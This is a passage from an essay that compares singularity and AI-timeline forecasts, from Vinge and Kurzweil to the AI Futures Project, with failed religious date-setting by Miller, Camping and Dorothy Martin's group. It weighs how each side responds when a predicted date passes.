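Vinge raised an even gloomier possibility, which he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. The best possible software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware speed. Hardware a thousand times faster would then add a fixed amount to what programs could do, and the next thousandfold increase would add only the same amount again. He offered this as what analysts might say in 2050 if no machine had ever reached human ability, without claiming it was true.

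More objected that even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. In his later dialogue with Kurzweil, More recalled that steel mills, electricity and the telephone had taken decades to have their full effect. Companies he advised often bought good software and then failed with it because they did not change how they worked. He thought the slower parts of society would hold back the faster ones, and since he couldn't model this, he declined to give a precise date. Kurzweil replied that people were adopting each new technology sooner than the last, and that two world wars and the Depression had hardly affected the trend in computing.

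Hanson's objection could mean that *a* is below zero, in which case there would be no explosion. More's objection implies a limit on how quickly an explosion inside a laboratory would change the world. That limit also applies inside the laboratory, because AI research includes waiting for long training runs and for people to make decisions.

### AI research done by AI

For a long time, supporters had little besides analogies to answer these objections. Walsh wrote in 2016 that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves and that every advance in them had come from human effort. As late as December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that no system had ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement.

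However, according to Li and colleagues, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using coding agents more and giving them more complex tasks. By mid-August, it measured agents running for 3.1 working days for every human working day. OpenAI cautioned that it had also added computing power, which makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate, and that the work still depended on people to steer it. The loop that Good described now exists, but people are still part of it, so the word "autonomous" still gives the sceptics' claim some support.

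AI could do a large share of research without speeding it up much because, as More objected, the slowest remaining part sets the limit. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would take 75% as long as before, making it about 1.33 times as fast. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would be ten times as fast, and at 99% it would be a hundred times as fast, so the last few per cent make a large difference.

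Mathematics provides an example of both rapid progress and what slows it down. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, then withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. As Li and colleagues observe, producing a result is different from checking, understanding and using it. But many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, so people no longer have to do all the checking.

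Vinge also suggested watching how programmers design large systems. He would bet on the singularity if they turned to less predictable, biological methods, and on Murphy's Counterpoint if they kept to deterministic engineering. He called this "more-than-usually-errant speculation", but it has held up well. Developers train today's leading models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and have trouble explaining how the models work.

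None of this measures *a*, the number that determines whether there is a surge or a wall. In the recent models that Li and colleagues start from, *a* depends on λ, how much faster research goes with more researchers, and β, how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When AI does all the research and better software means more AI researchers, *a* = λ − β. Hanson objects that β is large.

The estimates Li and colleagues borrow are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so a = 0.39. If software is improving at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity in 16.65 months. They give this figure as an illustration and say it isn't a forecast. In their version, improvements also arrive at random times, so the model gives a range of possible dates. As the explosion approaches, the uncertainty about the time remaining does not shrink relative to that time. Even someone who observed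 every improvement might need to see many before noticing the acceleration. For improvements of 10% each, their formula gives a minimum of roughly thirty at a 5% error rate, by which time the software would be about sixteen times better.

The result is very sensitive to λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast. Ord notes that economists normally keep λ at 1 or below because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in each other's way. With λ = 1 and the same β, a is −0.01, and the explosion disappears. Supporters can answer that better AI means cleverer researchers as well as more of them, but Ord says that the models treat AI as a growing workforce of fixed ability and that nobody has yet modelled the growth in intelligence that Good had in mind.

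## Dates, and what happens when they pass

A forecaster who relies on the feedback loop has to estimate how strong it is, and a small change in that estimate can move the predicted date by years or leave no date at all. People who find a date in scripture work from fixed numbers but have to decide where the count begins. Both kinds of forecaster have named dates that passed without the predicted event. Vinge's defenders say his forecast depends on evidence and a prophecy doesn't. The best test of that claim is how each side responds when the evidence goes against its prediction.

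### From Miller to the rapture of 2025

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, took his date from the Book of Daniel, which says that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller read each day as a year, and the cleansing as Christ's return to purify the earth with fire. He started the count in 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree that Miller connected with the rebuilding of Jerusalem. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gives 1843, but the count ends in 1844 because there was no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1.

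Miller first said "about the year 1843", then narrowed it to the twelve months ending on 21 March 1844. When that period passed, he admitted his mistake and kept waiting. That summer another preacher, Samuel Snow, argued for 22 October. In one Jewish calendar, that was the Day of Atonement, when the high priest used to cleanse the sanctuary. Tens of thousands of people expected Christ to return that day, and some farmers left their crops in the fields. Adventists still call that day the Great Disappointment.

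When Christ did not return on 22 October 1844, some of William Miller's followers went back to their old churches and others set new dates. Miller still expected Christ soon when he died in 1849. On the morning of 23 October, a farmer named Hiram Edson decided that Miller had calculated the date correctly but misidentified the event. He believed that the sanctuary in the prophecy was in heaven, and that Christ had entered its inner room on 22 October to begin the last part of his work. Nobody on earth could check this claim. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which organised in 1863 with about 3,500 members and now has more than 20 million, still teaches a version of it.

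Harold Camping, who ran a Christian radio network in California, suggested that Christ would return in September 1994, and later settled on 21 May 2011 for the rapture and 21 October for the destruction of the world. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC and added 7,000 years, because God gave Noah seven days' warning and, in the Second Letter of Peter, a day is like a thousand years to the Lord. He also counted 722,500 days from the crucifixion to 21 May 2011. That number is (5 × 10 × 17)², and he took 5 to stand for atonement, 10 for completeness and 17 for heaven. The same method could justify many other dates, because the interpreter chooses what the numbers mean and how to multiply them.

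When 21 May passed quietly, Camping reinterpreted the date, as Edson had. He said that God had begun a spiritual judgement that day and that the physical end would follow in October. After October he gave up predicting the date, and in March 2012 he called his attempt to name one sinful.

Joshua Mhlakela, a South African, predicted the rapture for September 2025 without any calculation. He said in an online interview that Jesus had appeared to him and promised to return on the 23rd or 24th, which coincided with the Jewish New Year. TikTok users spread the claim, some with advice on how to prepare and many more with jokes. After those dates passed, some believers moved the prediction to early October because the older Julian calendar runs thirteen days behind the modern one. The people who believed him had no church or membership list, so nobody can say how many still did.

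### *When Prophecy Fails* and its critics

The standard explanation of why believers carry on comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book argued that people find it painful to hold conflicting beliefs, a state Festinger called cognitive dissonance, and will work to reduce the pain. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can't easily admit that it was false. But if other believers support him, he can make the belief more comfortable by winning converts. The psychologists predicted that committed believers who had each other's support would recruit harder after a clear failure.

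They tested this on the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her group first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group and pretended to believe. They made up about a third of its members, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned reporters away now telephoned them, and the psychologists treated this as their main evidence.

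Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, read Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the book's central claims were false. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses the psychologists' own notes to show that the group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's leading follower, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August. The book says that none of them printed his letter, but Kelly found it in a magazine from September. The notes also describe members pressing five visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the 144,000 people God would save. If the group was already recruiting, its calls to the press don't show that it began recruiting more. Kelly suggests that the members were busy preparing to leave the planet before the predicted flood date, and that afterwards they wanted to respond to the newspapers' mockery.

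Kelly's most damaging evidence concerns Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up everything and could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the light only after that. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens. The psychologists therefore helped to produce the behaviour they were studying.

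The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later told an Arizona newspaper that no one could know the hour, citing the New Testament.

Kelly is more convincing about recruitment than about belief. Laughead told the same magazine, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Kelly counts this as backing down, but Laughead, like Edson, was reinterpreting a visible event that failed as an invisible one that succeeded. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened, and that the study's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly thinks. In AlterNet's *How a key psychological concept was undermined once 'UFOs failed to arrive'*, Poulomi Saha, a Berkeley professor writing a book about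 cults, accuses Kelly of cherry-picking.

Other groups give the theory little support. Kelly lists a Pentecostal group that did not recruit more after its date passed, a Baha'i group that shrank and lost enthusiasm, and two studies that found Jehovah's Witnesses recruiting less successfully after failures. A review of the field by Dawson (1999) still concluded that many groups survive, and recommended studying how they adapt instead of relying on dissonance alone. But scholars find it easier to study a group that still exists. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2023) bases much of its argument on this bias, which may also explain why Edson's cornfield is so well known. The evidence doesn't establish that believers always double down when their dates pass, so it doesn't support critics who say futurists are bound to do the same.

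### Always twenty years away

Futurists have missed dates too. The ultraintelligent machine that Good expected in the twentieth century did not arrive. The human population did not become infinite in November 2026, as von Foerster had calculated, and time did not end in 2012, as McKenna had predicted. In his 1993 essay, Vinge repeated the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid the same vagueness, Vinge gave a window of 2005 to 2030. His headline figure of thirty years ran out in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in general ability, but the window has four years left.

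Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested Platt's complaint in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, no matter when the forecaster was writing. Such a date is close enough to interest people and far enough away that nobody will check it soon. Armstrong and Sotala also looked at whether forecasters place the event just before their own deaths, in time to be saved, as a critic of techno-religion would expect, but found no such pattern.

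They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later found an error in the charts behind this comparison, and the groups look less alike in the corrected charts. In any case, the study shows only that many forecasters had a poor method, not that human-level AI was still twenty years away in 2012.

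Kurzweil's predicted dates have been unusually stable. Since 1999 he has predicted human-level machines by 2029, and since 2005 he has predicted a singularity in 2045. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The trend in computing power does not determine that threshold, and choosing a million instead would have given an earlier date.

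In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by Kurzweil's date of 2029. In the test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. Kapor argued that a machine without a body or human experience could not imitate a person for long. The two men agreed that three judges would spend two hours with each candidate, and that the machine must fool at least two of them and rank as high for humanness as most of the human candidates. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, but a two-hour interview gives a judge far more chances to identify the machine. The bet has rules and a last day, which neither Edson nor Camping offered.

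### A forecast that moves both ways

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, revises its dates more often and more openly than Kurzweil does. It became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an almost month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within about a year. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought AI had an even chance of matching top experts at virtually all mental work. The dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the earliest are rough reconstructions.

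| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Lifland moved his date closer in 2022 because he had badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. During 2025 he and Kokotajlo both moved their dates back. An argument about the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing real work partly persuaded Kokotajlo. Lifland's reasons included errors in the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

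Newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat from a prediction of doom in 2027. The group replied that 2027 had been its single most likely year, not the year by which it gave even odds. The even-odds year is later when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, much as the median income in a country is higher than the most common one. The scenario's title invited the misreading, and its website added a prominent explanation only in November 2025. But Kokotajlo had publicly given 2028 as his even-odds date when the scenario came out, so the group did not invent the distinction afterwards.

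In 2026 the dates moved closer again. By April, both men expected AI to replace a company's programmers at least a year sooner than they had in January, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They relied mainly on tests by the research group METR, which measures how long a coding task an AI system can finish, based on the time the task takes a person. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as he had before.

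In August the AI Futures Project added a simpler method. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the gain is u − 1, and the method assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that programmers would be dispensable when u reached 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date in spring 2028. Staff at the AI company Anthropic had put their own speed-up at 4, and the group derived a doubling time of about three and a half months from their answers, which would shorten the wait to nine months. The group thought the staff were probably overestimating, and admitted that it might have chosen numbers that confirmed what it already believed.

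Its largest revision came on 10 November. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and METR had just reported that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical pace, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive model three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They said the model had been wrong and began looking for the reason. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it.

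Outsiders can't check the most important evidence for this, because Anthropic removed it from the published report as commercially sensitive. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that critics doubt METR can police a company whose cooperation it needs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam points instead to data from inside OpenAI and Google. He says that between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario predicts. He argues that test questions need a clear right answer, which real work seldom has. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

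Miller changed his date only after it had passed, whereas the AI Futures Project has changed its dates beforehand, in both directions and for reasons other people can dispute. It also grades its scenario in public. In August it judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and admitted that China had not merged its AI projects as predicted. People who take evidence seriously behave this way, but that doesn't make them accurate. Kokotajlo's expectations went from 2027 to 2030 and most of the way back in under two years, so any one of his dates should be given a wide margin of error. Past predictive failures also matter a good deal to someone deciding whom to believe. When thezvi writes that they are not what matters, that is an argument a disappointed Millerite could have made too.

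### Vinge's signs, checked in late 2026

In 1998 Vinge noticed that he badly wanted to agree with Yudkowsky, who had argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge remarked that this pair of claims had driven many successful ideologies, whether or not the claims were true. His remedy was to watch events and compare them with the scenarios. Together, the 1993 essay and the 1998 replies list what to watch for.

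He expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work, and this has happened, most clearly in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. The manuscripts OpenAI released in October included solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems, which took an average of about three hours of computing each, according to thezvi's *AI #189*.

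Vinge also expected "true, persistent technological unemployment", as opposed to jobs moving from one industry to another. That has not happened. Unemployment in the United States is still low, whatever AI has done to particular occupations. This sign deserves more weight than most because earlier waves of automation did not produce lasting mass unemployment, so it would be hard to explain as the result of another ordinary wave.

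Vinge's related sign was that the best research organisations would stop running short of talented people. In 2025 Meta was reportedly offering individual AI researchers more than $100 million, which suggests that the shortage was acute. The superhuman researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 would end that shortage, so their forecast implies that Vinge's sign will appear.

The turn to "biological" methods that Vinge would have bet on came roughly on his schedule. In 1998 he guessed that within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems, and neural networks took over image recognition in 2012. He also predicted that people would accept some animal unpredictability where lives were at stake, citing the film dog Lassie as a precedent. Driverless taxis that rely on trained networks now carry passengers.

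The main sign against a singularity was supposed to be hardware levelling off in the early 2000s, and this partly happened. Around 2005 the speed of individual processors stopped rising rapidly, but the cause was heat, not the design difficulty Vinge had in mind. Manufacturers instead put more processors side by side, which happens to suit neural networks very well, and total computing power has kept growing.

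Murphy's Counterpoint is Vinge's idea that software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of points to an index of AI ability, which matches Murphy's Counterpoint if read literally. The group still expects an intelligence explosion, because equal steps on the index don't have equal effects. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold with every 15-point gain.

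Vinge set no thresholds for his signs, so a believer can count weak evidence as a sign. One sign was that radical ideas would spread ever faster, which the internet could have caused without a singularity following. Still, the signs could have failed to appear, and one of the most important has not appeared yet. By contrast, the wars and earthquakes that Lindsey's readers watched for occur in every generation.

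### "The takeoff has started"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, wrote that people had entered the singularity. Neither man was pointing to a machine that surpassed people in general ability, and daily life still looked ordinary.

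This resembles what Edson said about 22 October. Altman's metaphor makes the resemblance closer, since a traveller who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing its event horizon. Some people who fear AI talk similarly about a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. When Lifland wrote in November that humanity might lose control within three to twelve months, a commentator asked on social media what would follow if people had already lost it three months earlier. Nobody could tell by observation whether that had happened, because passing a point of no return need not cause any visible change at the time.

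Unlike Edson, though, Altman had no failed date to defend in 2025. He was also talking about companies and computers, which other people can examine. His essay makes short-range predictions of systems that find novel insights in 2026 and robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027. This year's results in mathematics have borne out the first prediction.

Altman's claim is weak because his singularity is "gentle". He writes that it happens bit by bit, and that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Vinge meant a change that throws away all the previous rules, perhaps in the blink of an eye, though he hoped for a slower one. Altman keeps the name but drops most of the discontinuity, so almost any steady progress would count as his singularity. He also sells the product whose arrival he is announcing. His claim could be true in his own sense without being evidence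 that Vinge's singularity has begun.

### What would count as failure

| Prediction | What would show that it was wrong | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow: Christ returns on 22 October 1844 | Christ does not appear that day | Failed |
| Edson: Christ entered the inner sanctuary in heaven that day | Nothing that anyone on earth could observe | Untestable |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | None exists at the end of 2030 | Open |
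| Kurzweil: human-level machines by 2029 | No computer passes the test he agreed with Kapor | Open |
| Kurzweil: singularity in 2045 | Computing power far below his figure, or such power with little effect on human life | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | None by the end of 2027, with no deliberate slowdown | Open |
| Altman: the takeoff has started | A stall of several years | No stall so far |

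A forecast that gives a probability can't fail as clearly as Snow's did. Lifland and his colleagues give chances of between 35% and 65% that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and neither outcome would refute any of them. One way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the result, so that a lower score is better. The colleague who said 65% scores 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it doesn't. One score means little, but scores over dozens of forecasts separate people who know something from people who don't. Because a singularity happens at most once, forecasters have to build a record on smaller questions that are settled earlier.

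The condition about a slowdown could excuse a missed date. Lifland and his colleagues want companies to pause, and if companies did so and 2027 passed quietly, the group could say that its warning had worked. Martin told her followers much the same thing about the flood. Nobody could test her claim that light from a house in Oak Park had prevented it, but outsiders can find out whether a company has stopped training new models.

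The next date is early 2027, by which Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI." That phrase is loose enough that people could argue for years about whether the prediction came true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the prediction precisely enough that it could be proved false, and gives that version about a 6% chance of coming true.

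## What is said to lie beyond, and what people are asked to do about it

The Book of Revelation describes the new Jerusalem, the city of the world to come, as a cube about 2,200 kilometres along each side, with twelve gates, each made of a single pearl. The city has no temple, because God lives there in person, and nobody in it dies, mourns or feels pain. Before the city appears, the dead stand in front of a throne and God judges them by what they did in life. Anyone whose name is missing from the book of life goes into a lake of fire.

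Prophets elsewhere have made similar promises. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), the sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes cites a Buddhist scripture in which a coming Buddha founds a righteous kingdom without war or want, where people live to the age of 80,000. Hughes finds that such prophecies always offer both a better society and longer, healthier lives. Kurzweil offers these too. But Revelation also describes a judge who sorts people by their conduct and a final state that nothing will disturb, both of which singularity writers mostly leave out.

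### Vinge's unknown

Vinge distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which are like human minds but faster, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which differ in kind. To explain why speed isn't enough, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation was about the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the post-human world would come from thinking about the strong kind.

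Vinge wrote that, from one angle, that world fits people's happiest dreams, "a place unending, where we can truly know one another", but from another it looks much like his worst case, in which minds of human ability serve as parts of larger ones. Both views assume that minds could merge and divide. He would not say which was right, because he thought ordinary notions of good and evil would not apply there.

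Vinge still hoped for some kind of ethics. He remembered that Good had proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you, though he couldn't find where Good had written it down. Most of Vinge's friends did not believe in the rule, since it is hard to say what the stronger party gains by keeping it. His essay ends with Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has grown too large for us to comprehend, a definition that does not require such a mind to be kind.

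In a piece written for a British science fiction convention in 1996, Vinge imagined a gentler future. He pointed out that bacteria swap genes so freely that a losing strain's useful genes survive in the winners, and that when a company fails, its employees usually live to work elsewhere. Post-human minds might compete in the same way, joining together to solve a hard problem and then breaking up into "smaller souls". He called this world frightening but not necessarily cruel. He presented it as one of several possibilities and did not promise it.

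### Kurzweil's sixth epoch

Kurzweil is much more definite about what lies beyond the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he places the singularity in the fifth of six epochs, when human technology merges with human intelligence. He calls the sixth "The Universe Wakes Up". According to Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, he expects intelligence to spread from Earth and "saturate" the universe, rearranging matter and energy until they compute as well as they can.

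Lincoln Cannon (2014), a Mormon transhumanist, quotes a dialogue from the book in which Kurzweil says that people need a new religion. In his view, the old ones mainly served to rationalise death, because until recently people could do little else about it. The new religion would keep their respect for human consciousness and add the importance of knowledge, which he takes from the arts and sciences. He says it has no God "yet" but will have one when the saturated universe becomes conscious. Fisher and Severini note that he gave the same answer in a documentary about his life. Since this God doesn't exist yet, it can't have promised to arrive, and Kurzweil's prediction rests only on his trends.

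Those trends don't extend that far. Our galaxy alone is about 100,000 light years across, so if a single mind filled it, a signal would take about 200,000 years to cross it and return. If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, most of the galaxies astronomers can see are already too far away to reach from Earth, even at the speed of light. Kurzweil knew the speed of light was a limit, and he discussed wormholes and the possibility of changing that speed. Waking the whole universe would require new physics as well as better computers.

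He expects individuals to become nearly immortal. Medicine would first slow ageing, then microscopic robots would repair the body from inside, and eventually people would copy their minds into other hardware. He concedes that information lasts only as long as someone cares about it, so even a copied mind would need looking after.

His hope is also conditional. Blog of the APA's *At the Cusp of a New Epoch* (2024) quotes him as saying that life on earth will be profoundly better by 2045 if people can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges. He adds that the same technologies could cause an existential catastrophe, such as a devastating pandemic or a chain reaction of self-replicating machines. The reviewer treats this as an afterthought, but the condition matters because in Revelation the city comes down from heaven whether or not people have met such challenges.

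### A wall or a fog

Christians have often said that the next world is beyond imagining. Paul told the Corinthians that no eye had seen and no ear had heard what God had prepared for those who love him, but he was sure it was good. Vinge claimed that the future was unknowable and gave no assurance that it would be good. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, people attacked this claim more than anything else Vinge had said. Vinge was surprised, because he was used to critics who doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person.

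Sandberg tried to clear up the confusion by distinguishing three versions of the singularity, which overlap with those listed by Bostrom and More. In the "transcension", people turn into something completely different and unknowable. The "inflexion point" is when progress is fastest, after which it slows, as on an S-shaped curve. The "wall" is the prediction horizon.

Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous version because it was the most overwhelming. People would say that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, and the discussion would end, as it does when a believer says "It is the Will of God". Broderick added that the wall can look like the transcension, but only because of our ignorance. If forecasters can't predict what will happen after 2040, that isn't evidence that it will be wonderful.

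Bostrom found a practical problem with the claim that the future is unpredictable in Vinge's sense. If nobody could know much about the future, however hard they tried, then nobody could expect any present action to make it better or worse, and there would be no reason to try to influence it. The argument seems right to me as far as it goes, though it proves more than Bostrom needed. A person who knew nothing at all about the future would also have no reason to fear it, and Vinge plainly did fear it.

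Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a good fraction of the speed of light. Its actions there would depend on its values, which its makers would choose, so anyone who knew what the makers wanted could guess much of the result. He thought it was possible to build a machine whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches, but he couldn't see why anyone would. He allowed that a serious mistake could leave a machine with values nobody intended. That possibility has since become the main worry, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about it.

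The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people were asking too much of prediction, which requires only a reason to think some futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who read the polls could call it very likely. The laws of physics provide a few reasons of this kind, since even a superintelligence presumably can't send a signal faster than light.

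Hanson criticised Vinge's favourite comparison, that humans would understand post-humans about as well as goldfish understand humans. He argued that goldfish can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and also have language and several sciences of the mind, so they should be able to grasp at least the general nature of a cleverer mind. He added that groups understand things that no single member does. He thought the view ahead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at the opaque wall Vinge described. He complained that Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried to explore those possibilities, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

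Vinge retreated to a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be harder to understand than past progress. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and that Hanson's view had come to seem more plausible to him over the years. Perhaps the conscious part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a person, but would have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by a vast amount of unconscious activity. Without quite rebuking his fans, Vinge said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, and that if the change came slowly it would be "a matter of life and death" to do so.

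Yudkowsky, then a teenager, drew the opposite lesson in the same discussion. He wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. He argued that superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what was good, so if they exterminated someone, the victim would agree with their reasons if given the same intelligence. His trust in them was about as strong as the trust Job's friends placed in God. He acknowledged that it depended on moral questions having true answers that intelligence can find, and wrote that he could be "suicidally wrong" if they don't. He gave up this position long ago.

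### Waiting, working and staying healthy

Expecting the end can make ordinary work seem pointless. The second letter to the Thessalonians addresses a church where some people believed the day of the Lord had already come, and it contains the rule that anyone unwilling to work should not eat. Scholars disagree about whether the expectation caused the idleness in that church, but preachers have used the passage against idle waiting ever since.

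How believers act depends a good deal on how they expect the good age to arrive. According to the National Humanities Center, American postmillennialists in the early nineteenth century worked eagerly for temperance, the abolition of slavery, and prison and school reform, confident that Christ was already defeating evil. Premillennialists expected the world to get worse. The evangelist Dwight Moody compared it to a wrecked ship and said God had given him a lifeboat and told him to save all he could. An interviewee in Christianity Today (1999) thought a century of world wars, depression and nuclear weapons had fit this outlook very well.

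The singularity also has idle believers, whom More called "Passive Singularitarians". He feared they would leave their salvation to others, and could imagine welcoming them only if belief in the singularity replaced even less reasonable beliefs.

In his reply to More, Kurzweil said that he too disliked passivity, because the technology might go badly wrong on the way. But he also said that halting progress was "essentially impossible", and compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. That raises the question of what people can do, and Kurzweil's most practical answer is to stay alive, which is a duty mainly to themselves. He and the physician Terry Grossman wrote a health guide subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, and he is well known for taking many supplements.

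Vinge's warning to Yudkowsky about pairing "good" with "inevitable" also applies here. People who doubt that the future will be good can be told that resistance is useless, while those who doubt that it is coming can be told how much there is to hope for. Vinge told Brin that he himself had probably entered the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need, and that a thinker who denies having any such bias is deceiving himself. He also pointed out that a claim of this kind is sometimes true.

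### Hughes's millennial types

In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) tried to separate these habits of mind from the forecasts. He observed that most research on how people judge technological risk had covered fairly mundane dangers, such as handguns and genetically modified food. He thought risks to the whole species brought out deeper biases, which he knew from the history of millennial movements. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, summarises these biases as four faults. The table lists these faults beside singularity positions, most of which Hughes classified himself in his 2012 article.

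| Fault | What the believer gets wrong | Singularity position |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian optimism | Gives the dangers too little weight | Kurzweil, the sunniest of the group |
| Apocalyptic pessimism | Gives the dangers too much weight | Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who expects machines to run out of control |
| Fatalist passivity | Treats the outcome as settled | More's Passive Singularitarians |
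| Exclusive messianism | Leaves the rescue to a chosen few | Yudkowsky's institute in the 2000s, which hoped to build a friendly superintelligence first |

Hughes also found a "Left Behind" version, named after a series of novels about the rapture. In Moravec's books, some people upload themselves and leave for the stars with the robots, while humans who stay on "slow Earth" risk having their matter and energy put to other uses. This is the nearest thing to a last judgement in the singularity literature, but Moravec's people are saved by upgrading in time, regardless of how they treated others. The futurist John Smart offers a milder, postmillennial version. He expects people and machines to join gradually in a global mind, which he compares with Teilhard's Omega Point.

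The typology can't show that anyone is wrong. To judge whether de Garis gives the dangers too much weight, somebody has to examine the machines and find out how large the dangers are. Hughes accepted this, and wanted people to use his list to separate well-grounded fears from the psychology that comes with them. He wasn't a neutral observer. He belonged to the left wing of the World Transhumanist Association, and by his own account libertarians and Singularitarians pushed that wing off the association's board in 2009.

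His messianic label is also out of date, because Yudkowsky no longer expects a small group of programmers to save everyone and instead asks governments to stop the work.

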